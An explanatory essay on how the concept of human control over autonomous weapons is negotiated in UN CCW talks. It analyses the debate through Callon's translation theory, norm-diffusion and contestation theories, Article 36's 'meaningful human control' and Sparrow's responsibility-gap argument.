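# How human control and similar concepts become shared or rejected in military AI governance

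## What human control means in military AI and who argues about it

In debates about military AI, human control means the role people keep in the use of force. These debates centre on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Governments put these weapons on the agenda of a United Nations arms treaty in 2013. Nearly all of them say that people must keep some role in the use of force, but after 13 years of talks they still do not agree on what that role is.

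At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element of compliance with the law of war, but said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria's delegate wanted humans always to remain in control and warned against "a myriad of national approaches", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Days earlier, Türkiye's delegate had stated for the record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. All three governments accepted the same report. Russia can read it as letting each government judge its own practice, which Austria wants to prevent.

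### What an autonomous weapon does

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how an autonomous weapon carries out a strike. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape, sound or radar signals. The weapon compares these measurements with a "target profile", a general description of what it should attack, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When something fits the profile, the weapon applies force to it. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular object that triggers it, and will probably not know in advance exactly when or where the strike will happen.

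An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (flying weapons that circle an area until they find a target) and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. A weapon that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, does not meet the definition.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines how the Harpy, a loitering munition from the Israeli firm IAI, selects targets. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it aborts the attack. People have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets,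 built the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the individual radar. The SPICE-250, a weapon from another Israeli firm, Rafael, does more of the selection itself. In one mode it learns what types of target look like and matches them against its camera images, so visual features stand in for the facts that make an object a lawful target.

Sari concludes from these cases that "identifying" and "selecting" targets involve many tasks, rather than single acts performed by either a person or a machine. In NATO's procedure, staff decide which sets of targets to consider, locate candidates, check the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful, rank them, and identify the target again before firing. An autonomous weapon takes over some of these tasks and leaves others to people.

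In September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks explained how the definition separates autonomous weapons from others. If the attackers have determined the group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, then people have done the selecting, but if they give the weapon a class of objects and it works out which ones to strike, the weapon is autonomous. The test depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warns that this test may apply widely. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to a strike.

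A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its definition, and the Geneva talks deal with weapons that complete the sequence without a person. Yet the human's decision may be little more than a formality. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that an operator who reads "95 percent probability" of an enemy might act differently if the screen stressed the 5 percent chance of a mistake. She reports no experiment, but the possibility is reason enough not to equate a human's formal approval with human control.

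### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and officials often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three usual terms to categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023.

With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The department calls such weapons semi-autonomous and includes "fire and forget" missiles, which fly to a chosen target unaided, in the category. A U.S. Senate bill defines the category similarly and lets these weapons acquire, track and identify potential targets and point them out to operators. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human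 out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person supervises it. The ICRC says that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, that many of these weapons stay in one place, and that most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. So militaries already limit these weapons in ways that terms such as "human in the loop" do not capture.

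The terms also don't specify when control is exercised. Trabucco imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle fifteen seconds before the vehicle enters a residential area, and requests its operator's approval to strike. With one second left, the operator is still deliberating, and the drone fires, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Engineers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had sent it there with permission to strike in remote areas. In her account, people can also exercise control through these earlier choices, which makes it harder to say who has it.

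### The law that control is meant to serve

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

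All three depend on circumstances that change. A civilian truck is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers to the front. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The ICRC concludes that people, not machines, must make the legal assessment. Since the weapon acts alone once activated, the commander has to be satisfied when activating it that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is realistic only with tight limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration of use.

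Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack, and no specific object has been identified when the weapon is activated. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. He concludes that unless the machine performs part of the verification, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position even the ICRC does not take. His reasoning about matching an object to a target type is hard to fault. But he too would let a machine take over a task only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform, and in practice that condition is likely to bring back many of the ICRC's limits.

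Trabucco notes that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control. It requires that weapons and attacks comply with its rules, and governments can disagree about how much human involvement that takes.

### Who takes part

Only states can adopt a treaty or a UN text, and they want different things from these talks. Austria wants binding rules. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to bring advantages under IHL. Türkiye opposes using the talks as a step towards a treaty.

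Armed forces act mostly at home, through their own rules and how they use the systems they buy. Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, and certain systems need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for "urgent military need". A country's officers may already be using their own definition while its foreign ministry spends years negotiating a phrase.

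The ICRC has standing in this debate even though it has no vote. According to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, it is widely recognised as the guardian of IHL, and states have adopted no treaty prohibiting or regulating weapons in recent decades without its active engagement. The ICRC also drafts provisions for states to consider, and offered two in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person, and the other would limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

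Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a binding treaty. It speaks in the sessions, briefs diplomats on procedure and counts the governments that support negotiations. Its count was over 70 in August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign told delegates that responsibility can be meaningful only if there is meaningful human control over the weapon.

Firms shape human control by building the weapons. Engineers at IAI and Rafael decided much of what the Harpy and the SPICE-250 do on their own. AI companies that sell to the military can also try to attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service has written about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

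Researchers such as Sari and Trabucco supply definitions and objections, and some researchers study the talks. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026) reports that a team from a University of Halle project on arms control negotiations attended the March 2026 session and recorded national positions with a questionnaire.

### How the Geneva talks work

The debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a binding rule on autonomous weapons could be another protocol.

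Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, open to every party. States outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend as observers. They can speak and submit papers but cannot block anything. The chair sometimes consults them separately, as he did online in January 2026, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

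The GGE drafts and recommends but does not make law. Its latest mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether that instrument would be binding. The group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to do this. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. The GGE's report then goes to the parties, who decide what to do next at an annual meeting or at a review conference, which is held roughly every five years.

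At each of these stages the parties proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a sentence, a report or a mandate that all the others want. The GGE ended its 2020 round of work in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report. Even an accepted paragraph stays provisional while others are open. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins from the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". At the review conference of November 2026, a large majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty but had to settle for one to draft an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

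A rule like this favours wording that each government can read in its own way, because precise wording gives somebody a reason to object.

### The competing phrases

Three phrases for the human role matter most:

- "Meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013, asks that people have adequate information about an attack, start it by a positive action and answer for the outcome.
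- "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the US Defense Department's phrase, asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, to a degree that varies with the weapon and the situation.
- "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", from the GGE's rolling text, asks for whatever mix of the two is needed in the circumstances to keep the use and effects of the weapon lawful.

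The Congressional Research Service explains that the American phrase covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand. Delegations in Geneva have repeatedly complained that the GGE's phrase is vague. Sari accepts the complaint but would rather leave the concept open than have states agree on a shallow definition.

Whether a weapon is acceptable can depend on which phrase is used. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy into an area where they know of no radar. The commander has decided where, when and why to use it, which may well be enough for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 wanted operators to know why any specific object has been suggested as a target, but here there is no specific target until the weapon finds one. Under the GGE's phrase, the answer would depend on how large the area was, how long the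 Harpy could stay in the air, and what else in the area might trigger it.

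## How a contested concept becomes shared: the theory of translation

The three phrases would lead to different judgments of the same Harpy launch, yet rival governments debate them as answers to the single question of what role people must keep in the use of force. Somebody first had to pose that question and get the others to take it up. The French sociologist Michel Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, developed a way of studying how this happens. He examined the work of three marine researchers who set out in the 1970s to restock a bay in Brittany with scallops. For a while, everyone concerned accepted the researchers' account of what was wrong and what to do about it. Callon calls the process by which one actor's definition of a problem becomes the one that others work with "translation".

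### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Starfish, a series of hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the scallops off Brest. Catches were also falling in St Brieuc Bay, but it had fared better, partly because its scallops lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer. Customers prefer scallops with coral, so the fishermen stayed ashore for half the year.

At a conference in Brest in 1972, the three researchers described how they had seen scallops farmed in Japan. Growers hung collectors in the sea, and larvae anchored themselves to these and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then spread the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in France, where the scallop is a different species. The fishermen had seen only the adults they dredged up, and scientists had hardly studied the early stages.

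The researchers turned this ignorance into the question of whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, anchors itself as a larva. In their reports, they also described the other actors in ways that made the question matter to them. They wrote that the fishermen were ruining themselves but understood their long-term interests, that other scientists knew nothing about the subject but wanted to, and that the scallops would survive and multiply if they had shelter. This step, problem definition, made anchorage what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, a question or concept that all actors must go through to reach their own goals. The researchers ran the only programme that could answer the question, so everyone had to go through them as well.

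The others now had roles on paper, but they also had other ties and habits. Callon calls the next step *interessement*, a play on the Latin for "to be between", because to interest someone is to put something between them and whoever else has a claim on them. The researchers did this literally with the larvae, hanging fine net bags that let water through but kept out starfish and dredges. They met the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the falling stock and the Japanese results. They reviewed the literature for their colleagues and pointed to the gap. All this is alignment of interests, which ties others' goals to the proposed definition and loosens their ties to rival definitions.

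Recruitment, the bargaining through which actors accept a role, took longest with the larvae. The researchers learned that more larvae anchored in the inner bay, where tidal currents were weaker, and within five metres of the seabed. Young scallops grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which hindered the flow of water. Callon calls these trials negotiations with the scallops because he wanted to describe people and nature in the same terms and not assume beforehand which would explain the outcome. The scientific colleagues bargained in the ordinary sense. They accepted the number of anchored larvae as sufficient, though it never reached Japanese levels, once the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted anchorage. The fishermen's representatives watched like amused spectators, as Callon puts it, and agreed without discussion.

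In November 1974 the researchers presented their results at the oceanographic centre in Brest. About a hundred larvae, converted into tables and curves, represented all the scallops in the bay. A few delegates represented the fishermen, and the colleagues who came to conferences represented their discipline. Callon calls this step mobilisation. He compares counting larvae to counting ballots, since both produce a spokesperson whose statements count as those of an absent population. He writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

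The arrangement did not last. In later years the researchers found their collectors empty, which they blamed on water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one successful season lay in a protected part of the bay, inside a concrete belt, until a large group of fishermen took them one Christmas Eve. The fishermen's delegates had committed them to a long-term plan, and they broke it without announcing any disagreement. Callon calls this dissidence, meaning that those represented stop behaving as their spokespersons had said they would. The laboratory's director and the organisations funding the work began to have doubts, and even colleagues wondered whether anchorage was the right question. Callon's account ends with the researchers redesigning the collectors and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

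Bargaining hard with a few representatives, human or not, does not establish what the rest will do. The researchers had taken the most trouble over the larvae, and the larvae still did not behave as the project needed. The fact that nobody had bargained with the fishermen is therefore not enough to explain why they defected.

### From scallops to weapons

The same steps can organise the argument over human control, although in both cases they overlap in time.

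| Step | Who acts | Whom they try to recruit or speak for | Through what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Article 36, followed by other campaigners and the ICRC | Governments, armed forces, weapons makers | The question of what role people must keep in the use of force |
| Alignment of interests | Campaigners, the ICRC, governments such as Austria's | Governments that want lawful weapons, officers who want predictable ones | Phrases that connect control with IHL, responsibility and reliability |
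| Recruitment | The GGE's chair and the delegations | Governments with opposed aims | Successive drafts of the rolling text, under the consensus rule |
| Mobilisation | Diplomats, the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots | Soldiers, engineers, civilians, governments that stay silent | Joint statements, counts of supporters, votes |

In the weapons case, the passage point is the question about the human role, not any particular phrase. Even Russia's delegate, who wants each state to choose its own methods of control, answered that question.

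The question of human control is a weaker passage point than scallop anchorage seemed to be in 1974. A government that wants a treaty under the CCW has to settle the question with the other parties, but one that only wants the weapons can build them while the talks go on, just as fishermen could dredge for scallops without waiting for the research results.

Diplomats and manufacturers both act as spokespersons in this debate. A diplomat who accepts a sentence on human control speaks for officers who may never have read it. A manufacturer reporting test results makes a claim about every later strike, including those in weather, terrain and clutter that no test covered. That claim resembles the researchers' inference from a hundred larvae to the whole bay, and it can fail in the same way. Dissidence might therefore mean a commander skipping an approval step under fire, or a seeker matching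 the wrong object.

### How others have applied the idea

Few studies have applied Callon's steps to military AI. One is Alexander Behrndtz's *Mapping the Field of Autonomy*, a master's thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark. Behrndtz reviewed the literature on autonomous weapons and compared official definitions, which differ widely. A 2017 British definition reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Under it, most if not all existing weapons are only automated, and the problem of autonomous weapons lies in the future. Behrndtz thinks the American definition is broad enough to include mines and torpedoes, which would mean armies have had the problem for decades.

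Behrndtz argues that governments can negotiate without agreeing on what they are negotiating about because "meaningful human control" gives them something to unite behind that hardly anyone will argue against. In Callon's terms, he finds an alignment of interests that has begun but not succeeded. The phrase started a new discussion about what "meaningful" requires instead of settling the existing one, and experts proposed competing lists of criteria. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes list predictable technology, accurate information for the user, and the chance to intervene in time, while Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list accountability, moral responsibility and controllability.

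That diagnosis is plausible, but the thesis has two weaknesses as a study of translation. Behrndtz credits the CCW with establishing the notion, whereas Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, before the first expert meeting. This error attributes the first step to the governments that Article 36, a small organisation without a vote, was trying to persuade. He also suggests that experts and states may count as recruited once they start to discuss the phrase. By that standard, a delegation that discusses the phrase only to have it deleted would count as recruited. Callon's stricter standard requires the actor to accept a role.

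Franco and Qiao-Franco use the idea of translation more loosely in a *Security Dialogue* article, which they summarise in *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They studied 19 military-themed games over six months through gameplay videos, player forums, fan pages and developers' press releases. In the games' stories, AI weapons threaten humankind, and the developers often mean this as a warning. But an enemy that kills the player easily is no fun to play against, so the developers make it weaker, and players learn to destroy drones in large numbers.

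In that study, translation means that a thing changes when people with other purposes take it up. A phrase from Geneva may change in the same way once it reaches a procurement office, where the people interpreting it have deadlines, budgets and a supplier to deal with. But nobody in the study recruits anyone to a definition of human control, and it does not measure what players later believe about real weapons.

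### Word, meaning and practice

By November 1974, everyone working with the researchers in Brest used the word "anchorage", and the researchers' colleagues had agreed on how many larvae counted as proof of it. What larvae and fishermen would do in later years was still open. A concept is stabilised when actors use it without reopening it. For human control, as for anchorage, this requires asking separately whether the word, its meaning and the practice are stable.

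A stable word stays in successive drafts without brackets, which mark disputed text. Governments that used to resist it put it in their own policies, and delegations stop proposing replacements. How often a word appears is weak evidence that it is stable, because a delegate may repeat it several times to reject it. People also choose words to defend what they already do. Behrndtz retells an interview in which an operator of the Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone, insisted on "remotely piloted aircraft" over "unmanned aerial vehicle" because "unmanned" implied that the aircraft flew itself. The operator admitted that it could fly itself if the connection dropped.

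One can test whether several governments share a meaning by asking them about the same case, such as the Harpy launch. If they would call the same conduct a violation, they share a meaning. Statements of interpretation are a sign that they do not. Türkiye's delegate made such a statement in September 2026, accepting the words but disputing what they imply.

Practice leaves other traces: orders that limit where and for how long a weapon operates, operators' training, tests that a weapon can fail, purchases that a ministry cancels, and inquiries after a bad strike. The best evidence comes from moments when people have a strong reason to break the rule. The fishermen broke theirs at Christmas, when scallops fetch very high prices. In the American case, it would help to know how often the Pentagon waives its own review of autonomous weapons. If officials waived it for every urgent programme,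 waiving it would have become the normal practice, whereas one waiver in ten years would leave the review intact.

The three levels can change independently. The real-time supervision that the ICRC describes suggests that practice is fairly settled even though the phrase is disputed, and such habits can grow into norms that nobody negotiated. Conversely, a word may stay in use for years while its meanings vary, because it works as a boundary object, vague enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough for them to cooperate over.

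In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) similarly separate a norm's strength from states' behaviour, since otherwise nobody could ask whether the norm affects the behaviour. They look for evidence of a norm in the reasons governments give. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, because without one it would have had nothing to explain. By this standard, Russia's remarks about human control in Geneva provide evidence about the term but little about Russian weapons.

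### Rival explanations

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the spread of norms, or ideas about proper conduct, as a life cycle with three stages. In the first, committed individuals and organisations, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments adopt it, a cascade begins, in which others follow because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging or a good reputation. In the third stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

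Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main cases. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty states, about a third of those then existing, gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure. The landmine ban spread much faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink infer that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. Tipping also depends on which states adopt the norm. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as Britain and France, which produced landmines. Others have moral stature, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela.

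Applied to human control, the theory predicts that support will build slowly and then jump, that governments that join late will do so without much public demand at home, and that the remaining holdouts will put more and more effort into explaining themselves. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 governments, more than a third of the world's states, that support negotiations. Supporting negotiations is a good deal less than adopting a common standard, and although tipping rarely happens before a third of states adopt a norm, reaching a third does not guarantee it. The theory also explains more about how many governments adopt a norm than about how its content changes as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink recognise that states often disagree over what counts as a violation, and they expect treaties and organisations to resolve much of this disagreement.

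In *Contested Meanings of Norms*, Antje Wiener (2007) argues that people in a negotiation may agree that a norm is valid while people outside it do not recognise the agreement. Politicians, civil servants, campaigners and lawyers from different legal traditions interpret the same words through their own experience. In another article, Wiener (2007) examines how agreements on norms such as human rights and non-intervention relate to the way people interpret those norms at home, and she expects conflict where people contest them. If she is right, a shared text on human control would start new disputes in defence ministries, courts and command posts, and some of the sharpest might arise in countries whose diplomats had voted for it.

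Contestation is narrower than dissidence in Callon's sense. In *A Theory of Contestation*, Wiener uses the term for practices that express disapproval of norms, mostly in words, and excludes violent acts. The fishermen took the scallops on Christmas Eve without expressing any disapproval. A government that accepts a paragraph and then ignores it, rather than objecting to it, is likewise not contesting it, at least not openly. Refusal can also be principled. Wiener (2020) traces her concept to cases in which mainly Eastern or Southern groups of states refused to comply because they doubted the moral validity of the liberal order's norms.

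Perhaps powerful states simply get the wording they want, and the theory of translation is unnecessary. If so, any agreed text will stay within what the leading weapons developers will accept, their practice will follow military advantage, and the wording will loosen as their systems improve. Finnemore and Sikkink describe two cases that fit this view poorly. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, while Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The landmine ban spread although the United States refused to join. Both cases are weak precedents for military AI, however, because women's suffrage did not require any army to give up a weapon, and landmines were an old weapon.

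The effect of power is hard to isolate in Geneva because the consensus rule lets a small state block a text as effectively as a large one. Each theory can explain the compromise at the review conference of November 2026. Critical states may not yet have adopted the norm (the life cycle), governments may have meant different things by it (Wiener), or Russia may have been strong enough to refuse (power). A researcher using translation theory would add that the pro-treaty majority changed its own demand to keep the objectors in the process, and would ask what role the objectors accepted in return. Later conduct is a better test of the theories than the decision itself. If a major developer gives up a military advantage to keep to a limit, that would count against the power explanation. If governments with the same text and similar weapons apply it differently, that would favor Wiener's account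 over the life cycle.

### Objections to translation studies

Callon centres his account on the three researchers, as he acknowledges, and presents everyone else as somebody they need. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, compare the model to a funnel in which many people's concerns narrow to one passage point. The writer then tells the story from that point, usually from the side of a manager, entrepreneur or scientist.

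Star and Griesemer's case is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment shapes evolution, and he depended on Alexander as patron and on university administrators, amateur collectors and hired field hands. They all had their own purposes, and several were trying to make their own work indispensable. Star and Griesemer therefore trace many translations at once, through several passage points. They find that people can cooperate without consensus, provided that each translator respects the others' interests enough to keep them as allies. They concede that their account still covers the director and the patron more fully than it does the collectors.

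The correction matters for human control because the history looks different from each party's perspective. For Article 36, it begins in 2013 with a phrase that governments go on to accept, dilute or refuse. But the US Defense Department had put "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive in 2012, so to Washington, Article 36 looks like a latecomer trying to draw governments away from an existing definition. To Moscow, both phrases look like attempts to set a standard that each state should set for itself. Using all three perspectives removes much of the bias, but some will remain because campaigners publish nearly everything they say and weapons engineers publish very little.

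A harder objection is that some actors hold power before the process Callon describes begins. Callon treats power over others as something actors gain by defining them, linking them together and holding them to their alliances. He sets aside where his researchers came from as "of little importance", but in Geneva it matters a great deal where people come from. The distinction between states and observers existed before anyone mentioned human control, and defence ministries do not get their budgets from the talks. Callon allows for coercion, listing "pure and simple force" among the ways to break an actor's existing ties, but he says little about who has force available, or why.

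Some researchers have tried to fix this by borrowing from other theories. *Technological Agency in the Co-Constitution of Legal Expertise* (2013) combines the ideas of Bruno Latour, who helped develop the translation approach, with Pierre Bourdieu's concept of a field, an arena in which people compete from unequal positions over what counts as valuable. The article examines how legal experts argue over American drone strikes, which can be called "targeted killing", a term that suggests law can regulate them, or "extrajudicial execution", which suggests they fall outside the law. It finds that the drones themselves changed the contest by bringing in technical specialists and making both secrecy and transparency central to legal expertise, but that this did not inevitably make the killings seem normal.

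An analyst who adds Bourdieu decides in advance that some positions are stronger than others, which Callon's rule against fixing identities beforehand discourages. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for the Geneva talks, because the rules of procedure are written down and nobody disputes who has a vote.

Callon's approach is also much better at explaining than at predicting. He admits that the connections in his story "become visible and plausible only after the event". If success is classed as mobilisation and failure as dissidence, no outcome can count against the theory. He might answer that he never promised forecasts, and that he claims only that his narrative is as valid as any other. His rivals are not much better at predicting. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theoretical account of why norms tip, and no criteria for predicting when and where they will.

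The remedy is to say in advance what would count as failure. The drafting provided for in the November 2026 mandate is an opportunity to test whether governments share a meaning of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If they do, their delegations can be expected to leave that wording largely alone and argue about other matters, such as whether the instrument will bind them. If they reopen the wording in the first sessions, or attach new statements of interpretation to it, then in September they agreed on the words but not on their meaning.

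## Defining the problem as a loss of human control

Before 2013, people worried that military robots might kill civilians, make wars easier to start, set off an arms race, or leave nobody accountable for deaths. No single remedy addresses all of these worries. A more accurate robot might spare civilians, but it might also tempt a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided. By the time governments first met in Geneva to discuss the subject, a few small organisations had combined these worries into one question about what control people must keep.

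### From killer robots to human control

Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009, and it began with a long list of demands. At a 2010 workshop in Berlin, most participants backed a statement that machines should not decide on the use of force. They also wanted limits on remotely piloted aircraft and bans on nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space. Some of these demands have little to do with human control over an attack, since a person could fly a nuclear-armed drone from take-off to target.

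In November 2012, Human Rights Watch urged governments to ban a type of machine, the fully autonomous weapon, before anyone fielded one. Its report *Losing Humanity*, produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that such weapons could not comply with the law of war, would lack compassion and would leave nobody accountable. By 2016, Human Rights Watch had made the lack of human control part of the definition of these weapons. Its memorandum to delegates in Geneva, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, described them as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

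In a report to the Human Rights Council dated 9 April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to stop producing, transferring and acquiring what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had debated them further. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, he told the council that human rights require people to "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". Of 26 governments, only the British said that existing law was sufficient. On 17 June the MP Nia Griffith used Heyns's term, lethal autonomous robotics, when she asked in the House of Commons what plans ministers had to join talks on limits, as Hansard (2013) records.

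These groups did not reach the same idea independently. Article 36 staff belonged to ICRAC, and Article 36 helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which Human Rights Watch took a leading part. Their agreement is better evidence that they coordinated well than that control was the only sensible way to define the problem.

### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) placed that ban within a broader legal duty to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control.

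The paper was about British policy, which contained a contradiction. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Ministers had already promised human control, so Article 36 did not have to persuade them of its value and only had to ask what they meant by it.

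Its own answer was the three requirements of information, a positive action and accountability. The information had to cover the reason for suggesting an object as a target, the target area, the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. Setting some of the mission's parameters is not enough, since people would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of target, context and effects.

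This moved attention from the machine to the human. A ban on autonomous weapons has to define autonomy, and officials can reply, as British ministers did, that they have no intention of developing such weapons. A duty to keep human control also applies to weapons already in service. Article 36 mentioned ships' anti-missile guns and munitions triggered by their own sensors. The argument that these weapons are lawful depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it operates. The ministry had given no guidance on how large an area or how long a search would be too much, and Article 36 left that for others to decide.

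Article 36 also made a legal argument for human judgement. The ministry had written that distinction and proportionality would be difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected that these are not problems to solve, because weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, and the law has force because people who could break it choose not to. This argument will convince readers who value the judgement itself, but a commander who cares only about results could still ask why a machine that harmed fewer civilians would be worse.

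The phrase soon lost some of its precision. UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people were repeating it without the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A crew that can switch a weapon off, for example, has some control over the weapon even if it knows nothing about the next target.

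Even so, before the formal talks planned for 2017, the British government called working definitions of autonomous weapons and of human control "an essential first step", according to Article 36's *UK government*. The government had seen no need for new law and had not accepted Article 36's three requirements, but it was now prepared to discuss what control meant.

### The responsibility gap

Human control can look indispensable because of an argument that the philosopher Robert Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, had made some years earlier. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom to try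 here. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible, fairly, for the deaths in it.
2. For a killing of this kind, the candidates are the weapon's designers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. The designers are not to blame if they warned the buyers of the risk, or if the machine learned from experience and made a choice that they could neither predict nor control. Parents, likewise, do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
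4. The officer is not to blame either if the machine really chose its own target, because the order did not determine the choice.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable machine will have.
6. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by arguing that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin and denies their families an explanation. He adds that it would make war crimes impossible to prosecute. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, and condemns a weapon only if it typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

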